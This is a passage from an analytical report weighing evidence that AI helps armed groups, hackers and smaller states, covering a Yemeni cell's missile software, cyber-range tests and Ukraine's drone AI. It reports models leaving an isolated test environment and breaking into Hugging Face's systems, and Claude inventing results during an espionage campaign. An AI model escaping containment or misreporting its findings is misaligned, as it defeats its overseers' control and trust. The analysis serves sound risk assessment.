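The cell used Claude in place of human software engineers to write the programs that steer a missile and keep it stable. Its members ran several copies of the model at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to check the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

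The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members went back to Claude to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. One failure shows little about the quality of the software, since new rockets often fail and the fault could have been in the hardware or the launch. The quick return to Claude may matter more. If a model can help find a fault in an afternoon, when its members would otherwise have waited weeks for an expert, the cell can test again sooner, even if each test is no more likely to succeed.

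Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built a set of simulation tools that work without Claude. The cell may also have moved to another model. In a separate case in the same report, a Chinese weapons researcher was already running a model on his own network alongside Claude, so a ban would have hindered him less.

According to Anthropic's report, the users in all four of its weapons development cases built software for hardware they already had and understood. The Yemeni cell therefore fits the pattern in which AI helps most when a group mainly lacks programmers. Its case is poor evidence that a group without rockets, a test range or experience could do the same. Anthropic also had a limited view of the overall programme, and did not say how many engineers the cell would otherwise have needed or whether it could have found them.

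Anthropic's chapter on conventional weapons covers six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four concern the weapons themselves, and two concern buying goods and gathering intelligence. Press counts differ because Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* includes only the first four, while Free Press Journal's *Yemen Weapons Cell Tied To Houthis Used Claude AI* (2026) includes all six. Only the Yemeni case included a live firing. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and stresses that they are not typical, so nobody can use them to estimate how many weapons groups rely on AI.

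Accounts also differ about who the cell was. Anthropic did not name the group. The National places it in Houthi-controlled territory, JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* calls the Houthis the likely actors, and Juelich names them outright. They are the obvious candidate, since they hold northern Yemen and have used missiles for over a decade, mostly with Iranian help. But all three accounts rely on the same Anthropic report, so their agreement adds no evidence about who the cell was. If it was Houthi, AI may have been valuable partly because it let the movement do some work itself that it would otherwise have asked Iran to do.

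### Plots by individuals

Some analysts think AI has so far mattered more to individuals inspired by a group than to the groups themselves. In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) found a significant increase in documented plots involving commercial AI tools. The plotters used them to learn faster, research and plan, picture how an attack might unfold, and get interactive guidance.

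A rising count of this kind is hard to interpret because ordinary use of AI was rising too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of the public uses chatbots in one year and 40 per cent two years later, and that plotters use them at the same rate. If there are 50 plots each year, AI will turn up in 5 at first and in 20 later, even if it never helped anyone. Investigators have also learned to look for chat records, which would raise the count too. A better measure would be whether plotters who used AI got further than similar plotters who did not.

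Two attacks on 1 January 2025 show why "involving AI" is too loose a description. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025), which reports research by the Middle East Media Research Institute, covers both. In New Orleans, a man drove into a crowd and killed 14 people. He owned smart glasses with AI features, but the FBI said he had used them to film the street on an earlier visit, which any small camera could have done. In Las Vegas, a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel, and the blast killed nobody else. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, but he was a serving special forces soldier, so he probably needed less help than most people.

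Aaron Zelin of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy has studied suspected Islamic State supporters in America and Western Europe who asked ChatGPT about targets and methods. He told The New York Times that none of the inquiries had led to a successful plot. This is useful evidence against large gains so far, but it covers only people whom investigators have identified and leaves out anyone who asked similar questions and has not yet acted.

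### Information the plotters could have found anyway

Sceptics object that a determined group would have found the same information without AI. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* uses as its test what terrorists can do now that they could not do before. On the evidence so far, that is very little. Nothing that Boko Haram's former members described was new to warfare. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University whose research agrees with Juelich's, expects AI to improve what groups already do more than to produce new kinds of attack. Byman and Subrahmanian likewise expect the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

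A test that counts only new abilities is too strict for an assessor. A group that goes from three successful raids a month to four has gained no new ability, but it does a third more damage. Broekaert and Clarke think AI only moderately worsens the most likely scenarios, but they warn that small efficiencies compound.

A more direct reply in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks, so easier access to public information could make attacks deadlier. It compares pairs of attacks with very different death tolls, such as the 2015 attacks in San Bernardino, where 14 people died, and Paris, where 130 died. But a married couple carried out the San Bernardino attack, while the Islamic State organised and armed the team that attacked Paris, so better information could close only part of that gap.

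The objection also overlooks that a plotter who consults a model avoids the risk of consulting a person, as Kempkey and colleagues point out. *AI and Bomb Plots* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2026) finds that police foil a large share of bomb plots and that some plotters now learn from mentors over the internet. To illustrate with invented numbers, a plotter with a 30 per cent chance of making a working device and a 40 per cent chance of escaping detection would succeed 12 per cent of the time. If AI taught him nothing new but raised his chance of escaping detection to 60 per cent, his chance of success would rise to 18 per cent.

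Using AI can also expose a plotter, because a hosted service keeps records that the company can pass to the police. A plotter who runs an open-weight model on his own computer avoids that risk. An assessor therefore needs to know which kind of model a plotter used, but news reports often omit this.

### Grading a report

An assessor can grade field reports by asking about the source, the counterfactual, the result and repetition.

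- The source is whoever saw the event. The assessor should ask whether that person saw it directly, whether anyone can check the account, and whether the person gains by exaggerating.
- The counterfactual is the group's baseline, such as a manual, a mentor, a sponsor or another model.
- The result is what changed in the world, and who measured it. A plan, a failed test and a successful attack are very different results.
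- Repetition means that the same thing happened more than once, in cases that do not all depend on one witness or one trainer.

The grade should apply to a single claim, because one study can contain both strong and weak claims.

| Claim | Source | Counterfactual | Result | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boko Haram trained commanders and set up AI units | Good: members of two rival factions | Not needed, since the claim is about organisation | Working units | Yes, in both factions |
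| AI made its bombs more powerful | Weak: memory alone | None | Nobody measured it | Unclear |
| AI helped ISWAP cross a trench | Weak: memory alone | Partial: an earlier attack without AI had failed there | A successful attack, by members' account | One episode |
| Claude wrote steering software for the Yemeni cell | Strong: company records | Partial: the cell had skills and hardware | One test, apparently failed | One cell |
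| Smart glasses helped the New Orleans attacker | Good: FBI investigation | An ordinary camera would have done | Filming before the attack | One case |
| AI helps insurgents make drone parts | Weak: an unnamed former official, quoted by The New York Times | None | None given | Unknown |

A claim with weak grades can still be true, but it should change an estimate less. In an invented example, an assessor starts with a 50 per cent belief that AI made a group's bombs stronger. A former member would credit AI 90 per cent of the time if it had helped, and perhaps 60 per cent if it had not, because people tend to credit a tool they like. Hearing a former member credit AI should therefore raise the assessor's belief only to 60 per cent, which is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6). A comparison with a similar group that had no AI would be much more informative. If it favoured AI 80 per cent of the time when AI had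 helped and 10 per cent when it had not, a favourable result would raise the belief to 89 per cent.

Repeated accounts strengthen a claim only when they are independent. With the same figures, accounts from two independent former members would raise the probability to 69 per cent, and accounts from ten would raise it to 98 per cent. Ten people who heard the same trainer praise AI in one training session might provide little more evidence than one.

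Predictions made in advance provide another check. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), which Juelich wrote with Stephen Casper and others, includes nine falsifiable predictions. An assessor can make similar predictions about a single group. If AI taught ISWAP to send smaller units, for instance, Nigerian army records should show smaller raiding parties and fewer ISWAP dead per raid after the training than before it.

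## Weighing the evidence from cyber operations

Access to a model should turn into operational capability faster in computer intrusion than in any other field. Nearly all the work is software, which models now write and run well, and an intruder needs few materials beyond computers and an internet connection. The missile cell in Yemen used up a rocket in its test, but hackers can rehearse against a copy of a network hundreds of times. A model can also carry out much of an attack itself, whereas the novices in the laboratory trial had to carry out its advice by hand.

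Cyber operations are therefore a favourable test of the claim that AI helps weak actors catch up. If the gains are small here, an assessor should expect even smaller gains in fields where actors also need metals, microbes or trained soldiers, but large gains here would be only weak evidence about those fields.

### Stuxnet and the case for organisation

Scholars of cyber conflict had good reasons to doubt that hacking favours the weak. Their best-known case is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that such an attack took the resources of a strong state. The attackers needed detailed intelligence about the plant, engineers who understood centrifuges, and a way into a site with no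 internet connection. They reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the type that Libya had bought from the Khan network and later surrendered. Iran still replaced the damaged machines and went on enriching uranium.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton rejects general claims that attackers have the advantage. She argues that the advantage in each case depends on each side's gains minus its costs, and that those costs depend mainly on how well each organisation manages complex technology. Attackers often succeed because their victims manage it badly, and because stealing data is easier than damaging a machine precisely. She estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But she judged that both sides valued their goals at about a hundred times the cost, so the expense probably mattered little to either.

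Max Smeets explains in *No Shortcuts* (2022) why few states have a working cyber force although dozens have announced one. A force needs people, exploits (ways of taking advantage of a software flaw), tools, infrastructure such as servers, and an organisation that coordinates them. He considers people the most important, including lawyers, linguists, analysts and system administrators as well as hackers. He thinks commentators pay too much attention to secret software flaws.

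All three wrote before a model could carry out an intrusion. Models can now supply many of the exploits and tools on Smeets's list and do much of the hackers' work. They are less help to an organisation that does not know whom it wants to spy on or how it would use what it collected. How much AI narrows the gap between weak and strong attackers therefore depends on how often weak attackers lack only technical labour.

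### Tests on simulated networks

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, that the best public models had gone in eighteen months from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65.

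The first complete success came in April, when Claude Mythos Preview finished a range called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the range as a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. By December, models were succeeding every time on a much harder range called Zero Energy.

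| Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had never completed it.

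Kimi K3's single success matters most to actors whom American companies refuse to serve. AISI and its American counterpart published the result in July, little more than three months after a model first succeeded. Kimi K3 completed about 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April and 28.5 for the leading American models by July.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that AI models increasingly gain hacking ability from better programming and greater autonomy, without special training. If so, when laboratories publish models that are better at programming, those models will usually be better at hacking too, whether or not the laboratories intend it.

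Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates the well-protected network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that this one had no planted route. AISI's only instruction to the models was to gain control of the research part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

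Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence of reliability under these conditions. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

The change from no successes to all successes may still exaggerate how suddenly the models improved. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 90 per cent of the time, and cannot retry, finishes 3 per cent of its attempts. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes 72 per cent.

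*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, shows a more gradual improvement on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges Irregular rated easy and 39 per cent of those it rated hard, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty category.

### Conditions of the December test

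The Zero Energy result comes from conditions that differ from a real attack in several ways:

- Automated protection ran on the network, but no security team was watching or responding. The NCSC had noted in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Nobody has shown that the Astra models can avoid a competent team.
- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A customer of OpenAI would have to get past them first.
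- A set-up error let the models reach internal systems without breaking in from outside, although they had no passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that AISI will test starting points both outside and inside the network in the next version.
- The testers had turned off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation.
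- The models worked alone. AISI did not measure how much they could help a skilled human, who might do better with them than either could separately.

The first four conditions made the task easier than a real attack on the same network, while the last means the test may understate what an expert team could do. The choice of network could bias the result either way, because the network had no cloud services, which most companies use, but also no careless employees or forgotten old machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that the network may have been more secure than those of many real companies.

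Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies without human help.

At least one real company has already suffered such an intrusion. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left what it believed was an isolated test environment, found a previously unknown flaw on the way, and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski regard this mainly as a failure of containment by OpenAI, but it also shows that such models can get into a working company's systems, not just a test range.

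Most weak actors do not yet have unrestricted access to this capability. Based on a lag of four to six months, Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to GPT-6 Astra at hacking to appear during 2027. AISI was already testing Astra in September, so Epoch AI's longer lag would put a comparable open model around the spring. In July, however, AISI warned that the past lag did not predict whether open models would reproduce the most recent jumps in ability.

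### AI in real intrusions

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state had used its Claude coding tool in an espionage campaign against about thirty companies and government bodies. By Woodward and Rogoyski's account, the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The group's tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, so independent analysts thought the coordination and the volume of work were what was new. Claude also overstated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check them by hand.

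If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work on each target, the same staff could in principle handle five to ten times as many targets. That is an upper limit, because checking for invented results takes time and staff may have been limited by something other than hours. The campaign is better evidence that AI lets a state carry out more attacks than that it makes each attack more likely to succeed.

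Anthropic's September 2026 report tries to measure uplift by how much AI increased an attacker's speed, the scale of its operations, and their depth, which is roughly how far it got into its victims' systems and data. The table applies these measures to four of the cases.

| Attacker | Speed | Scale | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian state espionage group | AI agents rebuilt its tools when security products detected them | Over 20 organisations targeted | Mail from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
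| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Hours from first access to bulk theft at one company | About 200 customers of one software supplier | Over a terabyte from one technology company |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Hotel booking, finance and AI companies | 26 gigabytes from one victim, but no access to the unreleased Claude model it wanted |
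| French-speaking activist working alone | A campaign of about a month | At least 14 of 42 targets entered | 12 to 26 gigabytes, including political parties' member records |

The table does not show what each attacker would have done without AI, because Anthropic could not observe it. The company judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Its investigators are well placed to judge this, but it is still an estimate.

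The gap between the attackers' own skill and their results varies widely between cases. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, so AI probably sped up work the group knew how to do. The activist's case is stronger evidence of a large gain, since one person broke into a third of the chosen targets and built a website where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement. The activist paid nothing for the models because they had stolen other customers' access.

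Anthropic's evidence only partly supports its conclusion that AI has "leveled the playing field" and that intent now distinguishes criminals from states more than sophistication does. The criminal and state groups used similar methods, but the Russian group knew which Ukrainian officials and drone makers to target and had a use for what it stole. It took the complete development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the design. A gang could perhaps have stolen the same files, but without an arms industry it could only have sold them.

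None of the operations in Anthropic's report depended on an entirely new technique. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results. A human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so greater autonomy did not always mean greater harm.

Another case falls between the small actors and the strong ones. Anthropic traced a Chinese-speaking group to Changsha and identified two of its members as undergraduates. The group had targeted about fifty organisations, and its automated search for software flaws produced more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. One of the students had already interned at a security company, so this is not a clear case of a novice gaining expert abilities.

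### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean state group. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that North Korean leader Kim Jong-un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation". Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving the thieves with up to $3.5 billion.

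The attackers who stole from Binance used one of its internal AI tools to gain control of two engineers' computers, but this does not show that AI accounts for the size of the theft. Ori Segal, who runs a security firm, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the use of this tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed a model. The attackers may still have used AI in ways that left no trace at Binance, such as to write messages to their victims. Segal's account is therefore good evidence that they did not need AI for the other steps, but weak evidence that they did not use it.

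The group's earlier record supports Segal. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) notes that the FBI had blamed the same group for taking $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. The Binance theft was about four times as large, but that may be partly because Binance held more money. The attackers got into a Binance engineer's computer in June, lost that access, returned in September with a fake job offer and waited until late October to take the money. Their persistence over nearly five months shows the kind of organisation Smeets describes.

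Binance also said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If the October theft was the only success, fewer than 2 per cent of the known attempts worked, but that one brought in billions. AI could therefore help the group simply by letting it try more often.

### Counts of attacks and flaws

National figures might show whether AI has changed the overall level of harm. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* states that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and misuse of valid accounts.

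The most recent figures are more alarming. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that an attack in the same period left some services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for at least a week. The prime minister called the attack "AI-enabled", which could mean anything from a better-written email to an attack that a model ran by itself. Some of the increase may come from people looking harder for AI involvement, as with the rising count of terrorist plots that involve AI. The November rise is therefore a reason to expect a real increase in AI-assisted attacks, but it is a poor guide to the size of that increase.

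Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported by the technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 per cent.

On these figures, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled along with the total, from fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025 to about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026. The 2026 number may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use flaws from the autumn. Some people find the steady share reassuring, since attackers have evidently not exploited most of what AI helped to find. The count does not measure harm, because one exploited flaw may affect three companies or three million, and software makers usually know about recorded flaws and can repair them.

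Defenders find many of these flaws with the same kinds of model that attackers use. In a two-week exercise, AISI had frontier models search for mistakes in a test version of its research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real problems. Developers give defenders access first, through restricted programmes. But attackers have the easier task once flaws are found, because they need only one way in, while defenders have to repair every flaw that matters without breaking the systems that people rely on. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours, which many cannot do.

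### Reach for small actors, volume for strong ones

AI can increase the share of targets an attacker can break into (its reach) or the number it can attempt (its volume). The activist gained mainly reach, since one person rarely has the skills to break into 14 organisations of different kinds. The Chinese and Russian espionage groups probably gained mainly volume, because states with good hackers could already break into most targets they cared about, given enough time.

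The table uses invented numbers to show how the two gains combine.

| | Lone attacker | State unit |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year without AI | 10 | 200 |
| Attempts a year with AI | 40 | 1,000 |
| Success rate without AI | 5% | 60% |
| Success rate with AI | 20% | 65% |
| Successes without AI | 0.5 | 120 |
| Successes with AI | 8 | 650 |

The lone attacker's successes rise sixteenfold, because reach and volume each rise fourfold. The state unit's successes rise about fivefold, almost entirely because of volume. AI therefore gives the lone attacker the larger proportional gain, but it gives the state unit far more extra break-ins, 530 against fewer than 8.

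Better defence also affects the two kinds of gain differently. Suppose organisations repair their most familiar weaknesses, putting 15 in every 100 targets out of reach of both attackers. The lone attacker's success rate falls from 20 to 5 per cent, and its successes from 8 to 2. The state unit's rate falls from 65 to 50 per cent, and its successes from 650 to 500. The repairs therefore prevent three-quarters of the lone attacker's successes but less than a quarter of the state unit's. To limit the state unit, defenders also have to detect intruders sooner and make each attempt take more of its operators' time.

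None of the intruders in these cases was an insurgency or a terrorist organisation. An armed group that recruited one person like the activist could probably match that campaign, and would soon be able to use an open-weight model instead of stealing access. It would gain most from theft, fraud and exposing its enemies' personal data, which need little further organisation. Damaging a power station or a weapons factory is more like Stuxnet, whose attackers had to understand the machinery as well as the network. The 3 successes in 10 attempts on a simulated industrial system suggest that models have begun to make this easier too, but a simulation has no real machinery that can behave unexpectedly.

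## Weighing the gains of states outside the frontier

Governments can use AI for work with physical results because they have budgets, factories and trained staff that armed groups and lone hackers usually lack. An assessment of their gains has to distinguish narrow machine vision from language models. Narrow machine vision picks out objects in images. Engineers train it on labelled pictures of, for example, tanks, and it can run on a small chip inside a drone. Language models such as Claude and Kimi work mainly with text and computer code and need far more computing power. Frontier models are language models, but most of the AI that armies have used to hit targets is machine vision.

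### Ukraine's tools

Ukraine has no frontier laboratory, and its war with Russia provides the best evidence of what AI can do for such a state. Much of Ukraine's military AI uses information from DELTA, a shared digital map that collects drone video, satellite images and intercepted radio traffic. More than 200,000 military personnel use DELTA, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war*. It began as ordinary software, and Ukraine added AI later.

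The fullest account of the AI is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers and mostly describes 2024. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* adds prices and some newer events. Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026) gives the defence ministry's own figures for target recognition.

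| Tool | Kind of AI | Reported effect | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target recognition in drone video | Machine vision | Helps identify about 70% of enemy targets | Defence ministry |
| Guidance for a drone's final approach | Machine vision | Raises hits from 10–20% to 70–80% | Interviews |
| Zvook, which listens for drones | Sound recognition | Detects them up to 4.8 km away, with 1.6% false alarms | Interviews |
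| Griselda, which sorts intercepted messages | Language processing | Replaces 99% of the human work | Its founder |
| Assistant inside DELTA | Language processing | None published | None |

The language tools save staff time, and none of them guides a weapon. For instance, the assistant answers common questions about using DELTA so that soldiers do not have to search the manual, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *АІ-асистент для роботи з DELTA став доступний усім користувачам*.

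The 70 per cent figure has no baseline, and the ministry has not published a comparison with crews working without the software. If the software marks 70 of every 100 targets and the drone crews would have spotted 60 of those themselves, it adds 10. If tired crews would have missed half of the 70, it adds 35.

### The effect of guidance on hit rates

The figure for a drone's final approach does have a baseline. A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio, and Russian jamming often cuts the link just before impact. With a guidance module, the pilot chooses the target from a distance and the drone follows it by camera. CSIS reports that this makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, which fits a starting success rate of 20 per cent. Reaching the same final rate from 10 per cent would be a seven- or eightfold improvement.

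At a hit rate *p*, an army needs an average of 1/*p* drones for each hit, or 6.7 drones at 15 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. Modules cost as little as $50 to $100. If a drone costs $400 (an invented figure), a $100 module that raises the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent cuts the cost of each hit from about $2,670 to $670.

The effect on the whole war was much smaller, at least at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones in all. If it had flown all of them as attack drones, with the middle hit rates above, the 10,000 guided drones would have raised total hits from 300,000 to 306,000, or by 2 per cent. A large task uplift can make little difference to an army until most units have the tool.

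The hit rates may also be too high, because some of the people interviewed make the modules and CSIS notes that commanders accept a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Both armies now also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt. A guided drone has a smaller advantage in hit rate over these drones, although it carries no cable and can fly further.

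People still choose most targets. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, citing The New York Times, reports that Russia and Ukraine have each used a limited number of fully autonomous attack drones. The head of one company claims that its model gave false signals less than 5 per cent of the time in training. If that means it wrongly flags up to 5 per cent of harmless objects, a drone that passes 990 harmless objects and 10 real targets could raise about 50 false alarms and 10 true ones. An army that let the drone act on every alarm would waste most of its strikes and kill people it did not mean to attack.

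In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand a situation as an operator does. An operation without soldiers is not necessarily autonomous either. In April 2026 Ukraine announced that it had captured a position using only drones and ground robots, but in a similar attack in 2024 people steered the robots by remote control.

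### What Ukraine's gains rest on

The guidance modules run small models on cheap chips, and Ukrainian engineers often start from free computer-vision software, so they don't need a frontier model. Ukraine's advantages come from several complementary inputs that other states would find hard to buy.

Data is one factor. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) describes Avengers AI Labs, a platform with more than 5 million labelled frames of battlefield video, most of them from DELTA. The frames include tanks in snow and trucks at night, seen through drone cameras. About 30 Ukrainian companies train models on them. The models constantly need new images because both sides keep changing their camouflage and decoys, and a state at peace cannot collect such images. *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026)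 reports that the chief expects the side with more data, and a better understanding of it, to gain the advantage.

Manufacturers also learn quickly whether a change works, because their products are used in combat. The army buys guidance modules as separate parts that fit many drones, so it can adopt a better module without waiting for a new drone. Soldiers need between half an hour and a day to learn to use the automatic functions.

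Ukraine's military was not always so receptive. Volunteers started DELTA in 2014 and 2015, and in January 2021 the army disbanded the unit that developed it. DELTA had about 50 registered users when Russia invaded in February 2022. Its developers moved the data to foreign cloud servers to protect it, and the system was soon helping to coordinate the defence of Kyiv. The defence ministry did not approve it for all levels of the armed forces until August 2025. The army made little use of the software for years, until it faced the threat of defeat. This history fits Horowitz's theory of organisational capital well.

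In May 2026 the US Army secretary told the Senate that American systems did not yet connect drones, sensors and weapons as completely as Ukraine's DELTA, according to *Hé lộ vũ khí uy lực nhất của Ukraine*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. The article also reports that Ukrainian drone units beat NATO formations in a simulated battle in Estonia in 2025. The United States has the best frontier models, so such models evidently do not produce this capability by themselves.

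Ukraine does depend on foreign companies for other things. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that the American company Palantir supplies software that combines intelligence from many sources and keeps a small team in Kyiv to adapt it to the front. Before Ukraine had this software, commanders could wait hours or days for information that was already in another system. Ukrainian engineers may also use frontier models to write code, as programmers elsewhere do, but nobody has published a measure of how much this helps them.

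### Russia's gains from the same war

Russia has also gained, which reduces Ukraine's relative gain. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that Russian developers adapt Western open-weight models, such as Llama and Mistral, and Chinese ones, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, rather than trying to compete at the frontier. For drones, the state lets civilian engineers and volunteers experiment, then pays to mass-produce what works in battle. Private drone schools train pilots on new equipment faster than official schools do and pass the pilots' complaints to the engineers.

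Bondar thinks Russia has probably already used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts who took captured ones apart found a computer able to recognise targets but no parts that would let an operator control the drone. The V2U has also killed civilians, so there is better evidence that it is autonomous than that it is accurate.

Sanctions have not kept Russia from getting the chips it needs for AI in drones. Investigators identified 705 AI-related components in Russian drones. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, and most of these were ordinary commercial electronics. Chinese firms supplied under 9 per cent. Export controls on advanced chips do little against AI in drones, because a small machine-vision chip is much easier to smuggle than the racks of processors that a large language model needs.

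### Announcements and capability

Most dependent states are at peace, and outsiders learn about their AI mainly from announcements. These are evidence of different things at different stages.

| Stage | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Germany's plan to use DELTA | Political will |
| Budget or target | Russia's goal of one exaflop of computing power by 2030 | Priorities |
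| Purchase | Ukraine's 10,000 AI drones | Equipment, once it arrives |
| Trial | Ukraine's SPECTR planning tool | Software that runs |
| Routine use | DELTA's 200,000 users | A tool that fits the work, or an order to use it |
| Result against an opponent | Hit rates under jamming | A gain, if the baseline is fair |

Even Ukraine, which has a good record, makes announcements that are only promises. *Defence Ministry developing SPECTR AI platform* reports that several combat units are testing SPECTR, which is meant to recommend courses of action and predict enemy moves. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*, describes another planning tool, Marichka, which is meant to cut planning time to minutes. Ukraine's success with drones makes these claims more believable, but planning is a different task, and faster planning is an improvement only if the plans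 are about as good as before.

An assessor can ask for a number that would embarrass a government if it were low, such as the share of units that used the tool last month. Spending totals do not help, because a state can spend the money without changing how anyone works.

### Gulf states

The Gulf states have large AI budgets but few results. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024. The UAE has produced its own open-weight Falcon models and agreed with the United States on a data-centre campus that would draw five gigawatts. Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN plans to spend more than $100 billion. These are mainly civilian programmes, and neither country has published evidence of what AI has added to its armed forces.

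Saudi Arabia's military record is a reason for caution. It has one of the world's largest defence budgets and was well equipped, yet it failed to drive the Houthis out of Sanaa between 2015 and the truce of 2022. A Gulf state can buy the best models on sale and will probably gain from them in translation, maintenance and office work, where staff can use a tool without reorganising. Copying Ukraine's drone units will be harder, because they depend on experienced pilots, local manufacturers and officers who let both change the plan.

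### Turkey

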